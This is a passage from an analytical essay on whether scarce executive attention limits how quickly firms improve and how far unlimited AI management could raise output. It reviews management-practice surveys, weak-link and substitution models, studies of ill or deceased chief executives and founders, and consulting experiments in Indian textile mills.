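Takeovers give a rough idea of how long it takes to change a plant's management practices, because the new owner usually has full authority over the plant and other plants to copy. Bloom and colleagues followed US plants that changed hands between 2010 and 2015. By 2015, a plant's management score had typically moved by about 31% of the difference between its old and new owners' scores. If a firm scoring 0.7 bought a plant from one scoring 0.5, the plant's score would rise by only about 0.06.

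These results don't show why practices change slowly. The researchers choose γ, the adjustment cost, so that scores in their simulated firms vary about as much as scores in real ones. If real scores barely move, γ comes out high, whether staff resist change or the executives who could push it through never get round to it. The estimate therefore can't show whether the cause is a shortage of executive attention.

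Bloom, Lemos and colleagues use the strategy scholar Rivkin's list of reasons why firms fail to improve. A chief executive may not realise that the firm is badly run, or may realise it but not know what to do. Some know what to do but feel no pressure to do it, and others can't persuade the people who would lose from the change. Unlimited AI advice could deal with ignorance almost at once. It would do much less about an owner who is content with modest profits, or a foreman who expects to lose influence if promotion depends on merit.

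The 2025 model also gives the people at the top a separate role. Each plant's revenue depends on

A × Kᵃ × Lᵇ × (C × M)ᶜ

where A stands for business conditions, K is physical capital, L is labour, M is the plant's own practices and C is the ability of the firm's central management. C is the same at every plant, however many the firm owns. Able leaders are scarce in this model, and output is about 15% higher when they can buy other firms' plants than when they can't. But their ability doesn't get thinner as the firm grows, which is what a shortage of executive hours would imply. The researchers do allow for such a shortage in passing, when they suggest that well-managed firms sell weak plants partly to save the chief executive's time for other things.

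Firms can lose good management practices, and new technology may be one cause. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of US manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021, and that plants with structured production management were more likely to use it. A companion study, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), found that AI at first made plants less productive, especially at older businesses. Among older plants, about a third of the loss came from abandoning structured management practices. The data stop in 2021, so they are weak evidence on today's AI systems and no evidence on AI that does the managing. They do suggest that a plant can have trouble maintaining its old routines while it changes how it works.

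### Is good practice good everywhere?

Most of the evidence that management practices raise productivity is correlational, and the causation may run the other way, since successful firms can afford better managers and consultants. The Census survey partly addresses this problem because plants also reported the practices they had used in 2005. Plants that adopted more structured practices over the next five years also became more productive. Comparing the same plants over time rules out explanations based on traits that didn't change, but not a new plant manager who improved everything at once. Reverse causation can also hide the benefits of good practice, since firms often overhaul their management when they are in trouble.

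The assumed gain of 10% per standard deviation has better support, because it matches the result of a randomised trial of consulting in Indian textile plants. But the economists apply it to manufacturers everywhere, and the gain could be quite different in a Swedish engineering firm.

Management also overlaps with other traits of successful firms. In the Census data, considered separately, management accounts for 18% of the productivity gap, research spending for 17%, employees' education for 11% and information technology for 8%. These add up to 54%, but the four together account for only about 33%, so some of management's share could equally well belong to the other three.

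Some economists object more fundamentally that the best practice depends on the firm, which Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen call the "design" view. Promoting people by seniority scores badly in the survey, for instance, but it may stop employees from spending their time lobbying the boss. A firm with a low score may therefore have chosen practices that suit it. If so, someone still has to work out what suits each firm, and executive judgement becomes scarce again.

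To test the design view, Bloom and colleagues built a simple version of it in which performance peaks at a middling management score. In that version, very high scores should hurt performance, and average scores shouldn't rise with competition or with a plant's age. In the data, performance keeps rising even at the highest scores, and scores are higher where competition is stronger and among older plants. This counts against the simple version, though the researchers admit that a subtler one might fit better.

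They also found some support for the design view. Industries that rely on heavy machinery put relatively more effort into monitoring, while research-intensive ones put more into managing people. In the Census survey, the link between practices and productivity varied a good deal by industry, although 92% of plants were in industries where it was positive. The link was stronger in high-tech industries, even though close monitoring might be expected to stifle new ideas there.

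The clearest exception, described by Bloom and colleagues, is Rasul and Rogger's study of 4,721 Nigerian civil service projects, such as plans to build dams, roads and boreholes. Organisations with higher management scores were less likely to complete their projects, while those that gave staff more freedom to make decisions were more likely to. Rasul and Rogger think that close monitoring weakened officials' own motivation. If they are right, introducing the survey's recommended practices there would have left more projects unfinished.

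## The case that physical work, regulation and weak links set the pace

A new borehole needs officials who run the project well, but it also needs a drilling rig, pipe and permission to dig. Some economists and computer scientists think steps like drilling and getting permission set the pace of most projects, because managers can organise these steps but can't do them. On this view, a firm with unlimited executive attention and perfect routines would soon clear its backlog of decisions, but would then have to wait for concrete to set and for regulators to read applications.

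Economists call such steps weak links. A firm can't easily make up for one by doing more of something else, so the slowest step limits how fast the whole project moves.

### Production as a chain

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production as a series of tasks in which one mistake can ruin the product. The name comes from the rubber seals that failed when NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. In the model,

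expected output = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α is how strongly output responds to it, n is the number of tasks and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes a mistake. Each q is a worker's skill, meaning the average share of the product's value that survives that worker's task.

Suppose a product takes 20 tasks and every worker has a q of 0.95. On average, the product keeps only 36% of its full value. If management is one of the 20 tasks and an AI does it perfectly, output rises by 5%. But if perfect management also stopped everyone else's mistakes, output would rise by a factor of 2.8. The model therefore supports the weak-link view only if management is one task among many. Kremer built partly on earlier models by Robert Lucas, Sherwin Rosen and others, which suit the attention view better because a manager's skill multiplies what the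 workers below produce.

Kremer also assumed that quantity can't substitute for quality within a chain, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Advocates of founder mode in effect assume the same about managers.

Jones's *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2010) applied the weak-link idea to poor countries. Instructions for making socks are little use to a firm that can't import knitting machines, get spare parts or rely on the electricity supply. A weak link in one industry also holds back others. Expensive electricity raises the cost of construction, which makes it harder to build the dams that would supply more electricity. In Jones's simplest example, doubling every firm's productivity eventually raises total output eightfold, compared with 2.8 times if firms didn't use one another's products. A study of one firm that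 gets a better boss could therefore understate the effect of better bosses everywhere.

Jones admits that weak links often matter less than one might expect, because firms find ways around them, especially in rich countries. A factory with an unreliable power supply can buy a generator. How much unlimited management could achieve depends on how easily firms can make such substitutions.

### A ceiling on what more management can add

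The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can stand in for another. To see what it implies, let X be the amount of management a firm has and Z the amount of everything else, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let a be management's share of the firm's costs. Economists often write output as

Y = [a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Now hold Z at 1 and let X grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero and the management term disappears. Output can then rise to at most

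(1 − a)^(1/ρ) = (1 − a)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

times its original level. If management is 10% of costs and σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ceiling is 1/0.9, or 1.11. Unlimited management would raise output by 11%.

When σ is exactly 1, the production function becomes X^a × Z^(1 − a), which has no ceiling, but a thousand times as much management still only roughly doubles output (1000^0.1 ≈ 2).

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the management | With 1,000 times | With unlimited management |
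|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 1.64 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.00 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.48 | 16.5 | no ceiling |

*Management is 10% of costs in every row.*

At σ = 0.5 the production function reduces to 1/((1 − a) + a/X), which is the speedup formula with a share of costs in place of a share of time. The two shares can differ widely. A director who accounts for 1% of a project's budget might hold it up for half its duration, so a low ceiling on output doesn't imply a low ceiling on speed.

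With a cost share of 10%, unlimited management can double output only if σ is at least 0.87, and can raise it tenfold only if σ is at least 0.96. People who expect enormous gains from AI management must therefore think either that management substitutes quite easily for other inputs, or that its true weight is well above its share of costs. The latter is plausible for executives. Using cost shares as weights assumes that firms buy each input until an extra unit is worth only what it costs. A firm can do that with steel, but it can't buy more of its founder's time, and Penrose's argument implies that it can't quickly hire equivalents. If the true weight of executive attention were 50% rather than 10%, unlimited management could at most double output at σ = 0.5.

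A low σ also makes shortages more harmful. With a 10% weight and σ = 0.5, a firm that lost 90% of its management would lose 47% of its output, while a firm that got ten times as much management would gain only 10%. Evidence that firms suffer when they lose a leader therefore only weakly supports the claim that they would gain much from more leadership.

### What is known about substitution

Most estimates of σ are for capital and labour, and nobody in this debate has a good one for management. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a review by Gechert and colleagues with an average estimate of 0.3, and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution between tasks. They think the capital–labour figure is, if anything, too high for this purpose, because it includes gains from moving whole tasks from people to machines.

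They also point to computers. Chips now have tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing had substituted easily for other inputs, firms would have used so much more of it as the price fell that its share would have risen. The same test could work for management. If AI makes managerial hours nearly free and their share of firms' costs falls, that would suggest a σ below 1.

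Jones and Tonetti use the ceiling formula to estimate how much infinitely productive AI would add to GDP. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so if AI did everything software now does, infinitely well, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. They then assume that cognitive work is a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise GDP by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at 0.5, but at 0.75 GDP would reach almost 3.4 times its current level. Current estimates of σ are far too imprecise to show which of these outcomes to expect.

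The formula also doesn't show which link is weak. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions require judgement rather than physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, but also negotiating a delicate business deal, which is often an executive's job. The weak-link view is therefore consistent with executive attention being one of the weak links.

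Much of the dispute about AI and growth concerns how long the weak links will last. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that economists expect much less growth than AI researchers largely because they take bottlenecks more seriously. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and annual growth approaches 10% by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in a reply titled *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30% by then.

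### Ten thousand engineers on one assembly line

The production function does not include time, but Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, discussed speed directly in an interview with the research group Epoch AI. He imagined a firm bringing more and more engineers and management scientists to an assembly line to improve it. Adding people speeds up progress, but as their number goes to infinity, the progress they can make in five minutes "just hits a ceiling".

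Many growth models put no ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up technological progress. They make the rate of progress proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is below 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times as many make it a hundred times as fast. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes an alternative in which the rate is proportional to f(L), a function that rises with L but never exceeds some maximum. One reason for a maximum is that researchers may have to run experiments one after another.

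Say it takes a day's production to test a change to the assembly line, and each test depends on the result of the last. In a year of 250 working days, the firm can run at most 250 tests. Ten engineers might choose some of them badly and go weeks without running one while they argue. Ten thousand good engineers, or an AI with unlimited time, would choose better tests and never miss a day, but they would still get only 250 results. To learn faster, they would have to shorten the tests, build a second line or find a way to simulate the existing one.

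Trammell and Korinek accept that better technology may raise the maximum, but say we can only speculate about how quickly. In the interview, Trammell said the limit exists partly because human brains exchange information slowly, which makes a big project hard to divide. A single large AI system might avoid that problem, but it wouldn't shorten a day-long test. How much it helped would therefore depend on whether the engineers had mostly been waiting for each other or for the line.

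We can't tell from past growth how low the ceiling is. Researchers have estimated the ratio of λ to another parameter, β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The same ratio could mean that research is easy to divide among many people but ideas are quickly getting harder to find, or that research is hard to divide but ideas are getting harder to find only slowly.

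Natural resources are a less convincing physical limit. Trammell and Korinek point out that resources account for less than 5% of income, and that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. They don't expect a hard resource limit to bind in the foreseeable future, though an individual firm can still wait years for a particular part.

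Trammell's other argument in the interview, which he got from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, suggests that AI could do a lot of managerial work without saving much time. Mishkin had to email him an explanation and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI could have written the email, but she would have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. Until AI could do both tasks, it would save her no time. Trammell concluded that the effects of automation could come later and more suddenly than forecasts that treat tasks separately suggest.

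### Safety, law and habit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case that change will be slow. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and changing how people and firms work. They expect the later stages to take decades even if invention became arbitrarily fast.

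Safety slows product development because mistakes in the real world can hurt people. AlphaZero, an AI system, taught itself chess and other board games in only hours, since it could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. Developers of driverless cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, which was then used to improve the cars. This took more than two decades because each round could add only slightly more cars in slightly harder conditions.

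Testing also finds errors that careful people miss. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. An excellent manager might have spotted that mistake in an afternoon, but could hardly have ruled out others without trying the tool in a hospital.

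Regulators turn some of these precautions into law, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let anyone rapidly scale up experiments on people, whether with drugs or with economic policy. A firm with unlimited management could design a better drug trial and prepare the application while the trial was running, but it would still need five years to measure how many patients survive for five years.

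Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about organisations is less of a problem for the view that attention is scarce. They say that much of what a firm knows is unwritten, that people need time to change their habits, and that each firm may have to learn for itself how to use AI. Drawing out unwritten knowledge, retraining people and rearranging their work are mostly management tasks. If firms adopt AI slowly because nobody has time for those tasks, more managerial hours would speed up adoption.

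Narayanan's view doesn't seem to depend on AI being a poor manager. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, he has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could hand most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor say their thesis holds even for AI that improves itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI.

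### Are bottlenecks chosen?

The main reply to this argument is that managers choose many of their bottlenecks, and a good enough manager can redesign the process to avoid them. SpaceX, for instance, avoided needing a giant oven to cure carbon fibre by switching to steel.

Redesign can also take a slow step off the critical path without speeding up the step itself. Suppose a builder spends eight weeks on foundations, then pours concrete floors and waits four weeks for them to harden. If she orders ready-made slabs at the start, they harden at the supplier's yard while her crew is digging, and the job takes about eight weeks instead of 12, a speedup of 1.5. This change takes very little executive time, but someone has to think of it before the digging starts.

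The ceiling formula leaves out this kind of redesign because it assumes that firms add more of one input without changing how they combine inputs. Jones and Tonetti's own history of US business suggests that such changes matter a great deal. They estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, the US would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity since then. The figure is shaky, since they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each period, and it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. But those changes took more than 70 years, and many of them had to wait for someone to invent the machines.

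Electricity shows why the reply is hard to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the historian Paul David's finding that electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Scarce attention could explain the delay, since the motors were available but hardly anyone had worked out what to do with them. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to slow learning, because firms could discover the new ways of organising work only by trying them in one industry after another. An unlimited supply of good managers in 1885 would surely have shortened the delay, but those managers would still have had to build some factories that didn't work well.

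Comparing similar projects under the same rules would help show whether physical work and regulation set the pace. If they do, the best-managed projects should all take about the same time, close to some minimum that nobody beats. If managers choose which steps hold a project up, the best projects should keep beating the supposed minimum, by using a different sequence of steps rather than by shortening the waits. A change of manager partway through a project would be even more informative, especially if the new manager had no extra money and the old schedule was still available for comparison.

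Such a test would have to exclude speed that didn't come from executive attention. A firm that runs three shifts is faster because of extra labour, and one that gets an exemption from a regulator is faster because of a permission that unlimited management inside the firm wouldn't provide. The test would also have to count redesigns that failed, because a manager who skips a safety trial and gets away with it looks the same, at first, as one who correctly saw that the trial was unnecessary.

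How quickly a firm improves is another clue. If management is valuable because it redesigns how work is done, a firm that suddenly gets plenty of management should improve only modestly at first, while it still follows the old process, and then keep speeding up for years as it replaces one step after another. If the weak links cannot be changed, the firm should get nearly all of its gain as soon as the backlog of decisions clears.

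## What happens when a leader's time is lost: illness, death and founders

A firm can suddenly lose a lot of good management when its chief executive falls ill or dies. If executive attention limits how fast firms move, the firm's performance should soon suffer. Economists have measured this effect in Denmark, Norway and the United States.

An illness takes away a boss's time while leaving the firm and the boss otherwise the same, and its timing usually has little to do with how the firm is doing. Comparing firms that have good leaders with firms that have bad ones is less informative, because successful firms can attract better leaders. Diamond (2026), in *Do CEOs actually matter?*, imagines solving this problem by moving chief executives between companies at random. He points out that the moves might barely change earnings if companies had already weeded out the bad executives and great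 ones were rare. One competent boss would replace another, so the experiment wouldn't show how a company does without a competent boss.

### Chief executives in hospital

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. They compared years when a chief executive was hospitalized with other years when the same person ran the same firm. This rules out explanations based on permanent features of the firm, the executive or the match between them.

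A ten-day hospital stay lowered a firm's operating profit as a share of assets by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 8.6% to about 8.1%, which is a 5.8% fall. That estimate assumes each extra day in hospital does the same damage. When the researchers grouped stays by length, stays of five to seven days cut profitability by 7%, and stays of ten days or more cut it by a full percentage point, according to a summary by their business school, INSEAD (2020).

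The executives probably lost much more time than they spent in hospital. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed an average of 39 days' work a year, compared with seven for those who weren't hospitalized. The difference of 32 days is about a seventh of a working year. These figures cover employees in general, though, and a chief executive may do some work while ill.

An earlier draft, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), gives more detail on timing. It covers 8,798 medium-sized firms with average sales of about $25 million. Hospital stays of under five days had no detectable effect. Stays of 30 days or more weren't clearly worse than stays of five to 29 days, perhaps because firms reorganise when the boss is away for long, but there were too few very long stays to be sure. Profitability was still somewhat low a year after the illness and back to normal after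 two.

Bennedsen and colleagues tested in several ways whether illness was hurting the firms or the reverse. They repeated the analysis using only illnesses that stress doesn't cause, and then only the deadliest diseases, which nobody would wait until a quiet month to treat. They also replaced the length of each executive's hospital stay with the length expected from the diagnosis. In the draft, 33% of stays for tumours lasted ten days or more, compared with 8% of stays for urinary and genital conditions. They found harm to the firms in every test. Medical bills can't explain it, since the government pays for over 95% of hospital spending in Denmark, and the firms' sales fell as well as their profits.

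A fall in profit is much larger, in percentage terms, than the fall in output behind it, so these results don't mean that the firms got 7% less done. If a firm has sales of 100 and costs of 95, and its costs stay the same, losing 0.35 of sales cuts its profit by 7%.

The effect on investment is better evidence about speed. In the draft, a ten-day stay reduced the investment rate by at least 16%, or about two months of a normal year's investment. A year later the firms still had fewer assets than usual, so they hadn't fully caught up. This fits with investment plans waiting for the boss's decision, though a firm might also choose to invest less because its profits had fallen.

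The harm was larger in growing firms, in industries with highly educated workers, in family firms and in firms without a board, as the attention view predicts. Growing firms face more unfamiliar decisions, and family firms and firms without a board have fewer people who can make decisions when the boss is away. Hospital stays by other senior managers had about half the effect of those by chief executives. The earlier draft had found no detectable effect for these other managers, so the estimate for them is less certain.

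In the draft, a chief executive's illness did no detectable harm to profits when the executive was new to the job, but considerable harm when the executive had held it for three to seven years. This result fits less well with a simple shortage of hours. An hour of a chief executive's time seems to be worth more once the executive knows the firm, as Penrose's theory of growth implies.

An earlier paper by Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, also called *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), found that firms did worse after the death of a chief executive's spouse, parent or child. A grieving executive still has the same knowledge, contacts and authority, and has mostly lost time and concentration, so this is one of the cleanest tests of attention. Divorce seems to hurt profits too, according to research by Kleindienst and colleagues cited in *Employee health and firm performance* (2025), but a failing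 business can help to cause a divorce.

### When a founder dies

A firm whose founder dies loses much more than the founder's time. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, Becker and Hvide (2015) studied 16,127 Norwegian companies started between 1999 and 2007, each with one initial majority owner. In 205 of them, that person died before the end of 2010. Becker and Hvide matched each of these companies with one that started in the same year and had a similar founder who lived. The two groups had performed alike until the deaths, so Becker and Hvide attribute later differences to the loss of the founder.

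Sales at companies that lost their founder fell by about 51% compared with the paired companies, counting closed companies' sales as zero. Companies without their founder were 13 percentage points less likely to be operating one to two years later, and 14 points less likely after three to five years. Twenty percent of them went bankrupt, compared with 10% of the paired companies. Becker and Hvide found no recovery even after five years, although they had expected the decline to be temporary.

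Many of these companies were tiny, with a median of three employees in their first year, so some closures were to be expected. The harm was still substantial in companies with five to eight employees, but Becker and Hvide couldn't detect any in the largest fifth. The harm was also large in companies up to seven years old and weaker in older ones.

Their final version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), revised some of these findings. It covers nearly 1,500 deaths, because it counts anyone who initially owned at least 10% of a company. Small startups mostly suffered by closing and larger ones by growing less, with sales about 60% lower on average. Monash Business School's account of the research, *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, adds that even startups more than eight years old had a large and lasting fall in sales.

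The 60% figure may not be reliable because it can depend on the units used to measure sales. Becker and Hvide used a transformation that works much like a logarithm but can handle companies with no sales. If sales drop from one million kroner to zero, the transformed figure falls by 14.5 when sales are measured in kroner but by only 7.6 when they are measured in thousands of kroner. Later researchers have avoided the transformation for this reason. The evidence on closures and bankruptcies doesn't have this problem.

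Becker and Hvide also tested whether any sudden change of chief executive would do as much damage. In the 2015 sample, they compared 142 deaths of chief executives who had founded or co-founded their companies with 114 deaths of chief executives who hadn't. The founders' deaths did much more harm. The damage came mostly from the deaths of founders who worked at their companies, while the deaths of minority owners had little or no effect. This gives some support to the founder-mode claim that a founder's judgement is hard to replace.

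But founders also have relationships that a successor can't simply take over. Medeiros (2021) found that a founder's death made Brazilian startups 7 percentage points more likely to default on their loans. In an earlier draft, Medeiros reported that credit to these startups fell by 63%. Both effects came mainly from startups whose founders also managed them. If lenders had trusted the founder personally, an equally capable successor with plenty of time might still have had trouble borrowing.

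### Founders and early employees

Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, looked at whether only founders are this hard to replace. In US census records for startups founded between 1990 and 2015, they found about 25,000 where a member of the first-year team had died at age 60 or younger. They matched each to a startup of the same age, legal form, industry and state, whose team was the same size and similar in age.

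The records don't list a corporation's founders, so Choi and colleagues counted its three best-paid people as founders if they had been there from the start. For a sole proprietorship, they counted the owner and the two best-paid employees. They called everyone else who worked at the firm in its first year an "early joiner". Few early joiners would have had authority over the whole firm.

| Who died | Age of the firm at the death | Change in employment | Change in revenue |
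|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Up to 5 years | −25% | −29% |
| Founder | 6 to 11 years | −24% | −28% |
| Early joiner | Up to 5 years | −6% | −6% |
| Early joiner | 6 to 11 years | −10% | −10% |

*Average change over the following five years, compared with matched startups, including firms that closed.*

Losing a founder hurt older startups about as much as younger ones, which again suggests that the companies depended on their founders for years. Losing an early joiner did more harm as the company aged, perhaps because the early joiners who stayed took on more important roles.

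Most of the difference between losing a founder and losing an early joiner comes from companies that closed. A company was about 26% more likely to close within a year of losing a founder, but only 2% more likely after losing an early joiner. Among companies that survived, losing a founder reduced employment by 6.9% and losing an early joiner reduced it by 3.5%, so the founder effect was about twice as large, compared with four times when companies that closed are included.

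These losses were still visible ten years later. A shortage of working hours is unlikely to explain them, because a company can usually replace a person's hours within months. Companies that lost someone who had joined in their second year also lost hours, but they recovered within about five years. This suggests that a few lost months don't do permanent damage to a startup, for instance by letting a rival win its customers.

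Choi and colleagues think the first-year team holds much of what they call organization capital, a company's own norms, routines and unwritten knowledge. In support of this, they found that losing an early joiner did about twice as much harm in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where a company depends more on its relationships with particular customers. The harm was also greater in small teams, where each person would hold a larger share of the knowledge.

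Grief among colleagues might explain some of the damage, but probably not most of it. The damage was greater when the person who died had earned more before joining, and colleagues have no obvious reason to grieve more for someone with a higher previous salary.

### How much leaders differ from one another

Another group of researchers has studied how much a firm's results depend on which leader it has. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked top managers who moved between firms. In outline, they broke each firm's results in a given year into parts:

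result = firm effect + year effect + manager effect + effect of other measured conditions + remainder

The manager effect, or manager fixed effect, is the part of firms' behaviour that follows a manager from one firm to the next. If firms tend to borrow more after a particular manager joins, that manager has a positive effect on borrowing. Bertrand and Schoar found that these effects accounted for a significant part of the differences in how firms invest, finance themselves and organise their work.

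However, firms choose their managers, so a board that has already decided to borrow more may hire someone known for handling debt, and the borrowing will then look like the manager's doing. The Danish studies of hospitalized executives avoid this problem because the board doesn't choose when an executive gets ill.

Luck can also look like a manager effect. Suppose a firm's profits vary randomly from year to year, and each chief executive lasts five years. Some executives will have luckier terms than others, so their average profits will differ. With many executives, these differences will account for about a fifth of the variation in profits, even though no executive had any influence.

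Markus Fitza, a management researcher, simulated firms whose performance depended entirely on chance. He applied the usual statistical method to these firms and to real ones, and concluded that chance could account for over 70% of the effect that past studies attributed to chief executives, according to Carrier Management (2015), an insurance trade publication.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, replied that better statistical methods show a real effect. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that their methods don't remove the problem under realistic assumptions about luck. One reason is that if a lucky contract raises profits for three years rather than one, good years will cluster under the same boss more often. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) analysed 60 years of US data and found that chief executives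 explained a growing share of the differences in performance. That growth is harder to attribute to luck, unless lucky spells now last longer or executives' terms have become shorter.

This dispute matters less than it seems to the question of whether attention is scarce, because these studies measure how much leaders differ from one another, not what any leader's time is worth. If every firm had an equally good chief executive, any measured effect of chief executives would be due to luck, even if every firm would collapse without one. So Fitza could be right about chance, and the Danish firms could still have suffered when their bosses fell ill.

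### Why scarce attention can magnify small differences

A shortage of attention may be one reason why leaders have different effects. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos model a manager who doesn't have time to understand everything and must decide what to concentrate on.

When a business is complex, a small difference in its leader's expertise can make a large difference to what the firm does. For example, of two candidates to run a firm that makes and sells kitchen equipment, one might know slightly more about manufacturing and the other slightly more about marketing. If the business is simple, either can keep up with both subjects by spending extra time on their weaker one, and the firm will look much the same whoever gets the job. If the business is complex, neither can master both. Each gets the most from an hour by spending it on the subject they already understand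 better, so one would build the firm around engineering and the other around advertising.

In their model, owners therefore prefer a specialist only when the business is complex. This could help explain why the Danish firms suffered most in growing markets and in industries with highly educated workers, since a stand-in with slightly different expertise might concentrate on very different problems. The model also implies that who is in charge would matter less if attention were plentiful. With unlimited time to study both manufacturing and marketing, the two candidates would make more similar decisions.

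The model concerns what firms do rather than how fast they do it. For example, a firm whose boss neglects marketing might launch its product on schedule but fail to sell it.

### What chief executives do with their time

If attention is scarce, how executives use it should matter. In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat, Hansen and Sadun (2020) collected diaries from 1,114 chief executives in six countries that recorded each activity, including who took part. They then used a machine-learning algorithm to find which activities tended to go together.

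The study found two broad styles of executive. "Leaders" spent more of their time in high-level meetings that brought several parts of the business together, while "managers" spent more of it meeting individually with people in core functions such as production. Most executives did some of both.

Firms that hired leaders performed better, but the difference appeared only about three years after the new chief executive arrived. These firms weren't already doing better when the executive took over, so it is less likely that thriving firms simply let their bosses spend more time in high-level meetings. The delay also fits the evidence that management practices change slowly.

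The researchers' estimates suggest that some firms do better with a manager than with a leader, and that the difference in performance arises because too few of the firms that need a leader have one. A firm with the wrong kind of executive might therefore gain little if that executive worked longer hours in the same style.

### From the cost of losing a leader to the value of more attention

The Danish hospital stays come closest to removing only a leader's hours, but some of the harm may have arisen because nobody else had the authority to sign contracts while the boss was away. This would also fit the larger effects in family firms and firms without boards. If this explanation is right, a firm could avoid much of the harm by letting a deputy sign, without adding executive hours.

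Some firms also do better without their leader. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) studied how share prices moved when chief executives died. Some deaths lowered the company's value, while others, particularly those of older executives, tended to raise it. These reactions predicted later changes in the companies' operating performance, so investors seem to have judged the executives fairly accurately. Becker and Hvide mention a 1985 study by Johnson and colleagues of 53 deaths of senior managers at listed US companies, in which share prices rose when the chief executive who died was also the founder. A founder who is essential to a three-year-old startup may be holding back a large company decades later, and giving that founder more hours would presumably make matters worse.

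Even when a leader's time is clearly valuable, the cost of losing some of it doesn't show how much a firm would gain from having more, because the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a chief executive misses 14% of the year and the firm's output falls by 1%. Using the same production function as before, and choosing the weight on attention so that the loss is 1% in each case, gives very different results:

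| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the attention | Output with 1,000 times the attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 9.7 |

In the first case, a thousand times as much attention adds 7% to output, and in the last it raises output almost tenfold. All three firms lose the same 1% when the boss is ill, so researchers can't distinguish the cases by studying absent executives. They need evidence from firms that gained management, such as experiments that provide consultants.

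## What happens when management is added: experiments and wartime programmes

In a randomised experiment, researchers can give some firms more management and leave similar firms alone. The best-known one began in 2008 in weaving mills near Mumbai.

### Consultants in Indian weaving mills

For *Does Management Matter?* (2011), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues offered 66 textile firms free help from a large international consulting firm, but only 17 accepted. Most of the others said they didn't need help or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time, about a day a week. The firms with the least executive attention to spare may therefore have stayed out of the experiment.

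The 17 firms were all family-owned and had about 270 employees on average. The researchers randomly chose 14 plants for the full treatment and six plants, at other firms, as controls. In the first month, consultants spent about 15 days at each of the 20 plants studying how it worked, and then gave its managers detailed recommendations. After that, the control plants got only occasional advice from consultants who came to collect data. At the other 14, consultants stayed for another four months, at the same rate, to help put the recommendations into practice. When a plant started holding daily production meetings, for example, a consultant attended for the first few weeks and helped the managers run them. Treated plants got 733 hours of consulting on average, and control plants got 225.

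The consultants focused on 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing looms before they break down and storing yarn by type and colour. Before the consultants came, 93% of the treated plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% checked the records daily or by type of defect. None had a standard way of acting on the records.

The treated plants went from using 26% of the practices to 63%, a rise of about 38 percentage points. The control plants, which had also received recommendations, rose by only 12 points. So an adviser who diagnoses a plant's problems and then mostly leaves might change about a third as much as one who stays to help, and the same might be true of an AI system that only writes reports.

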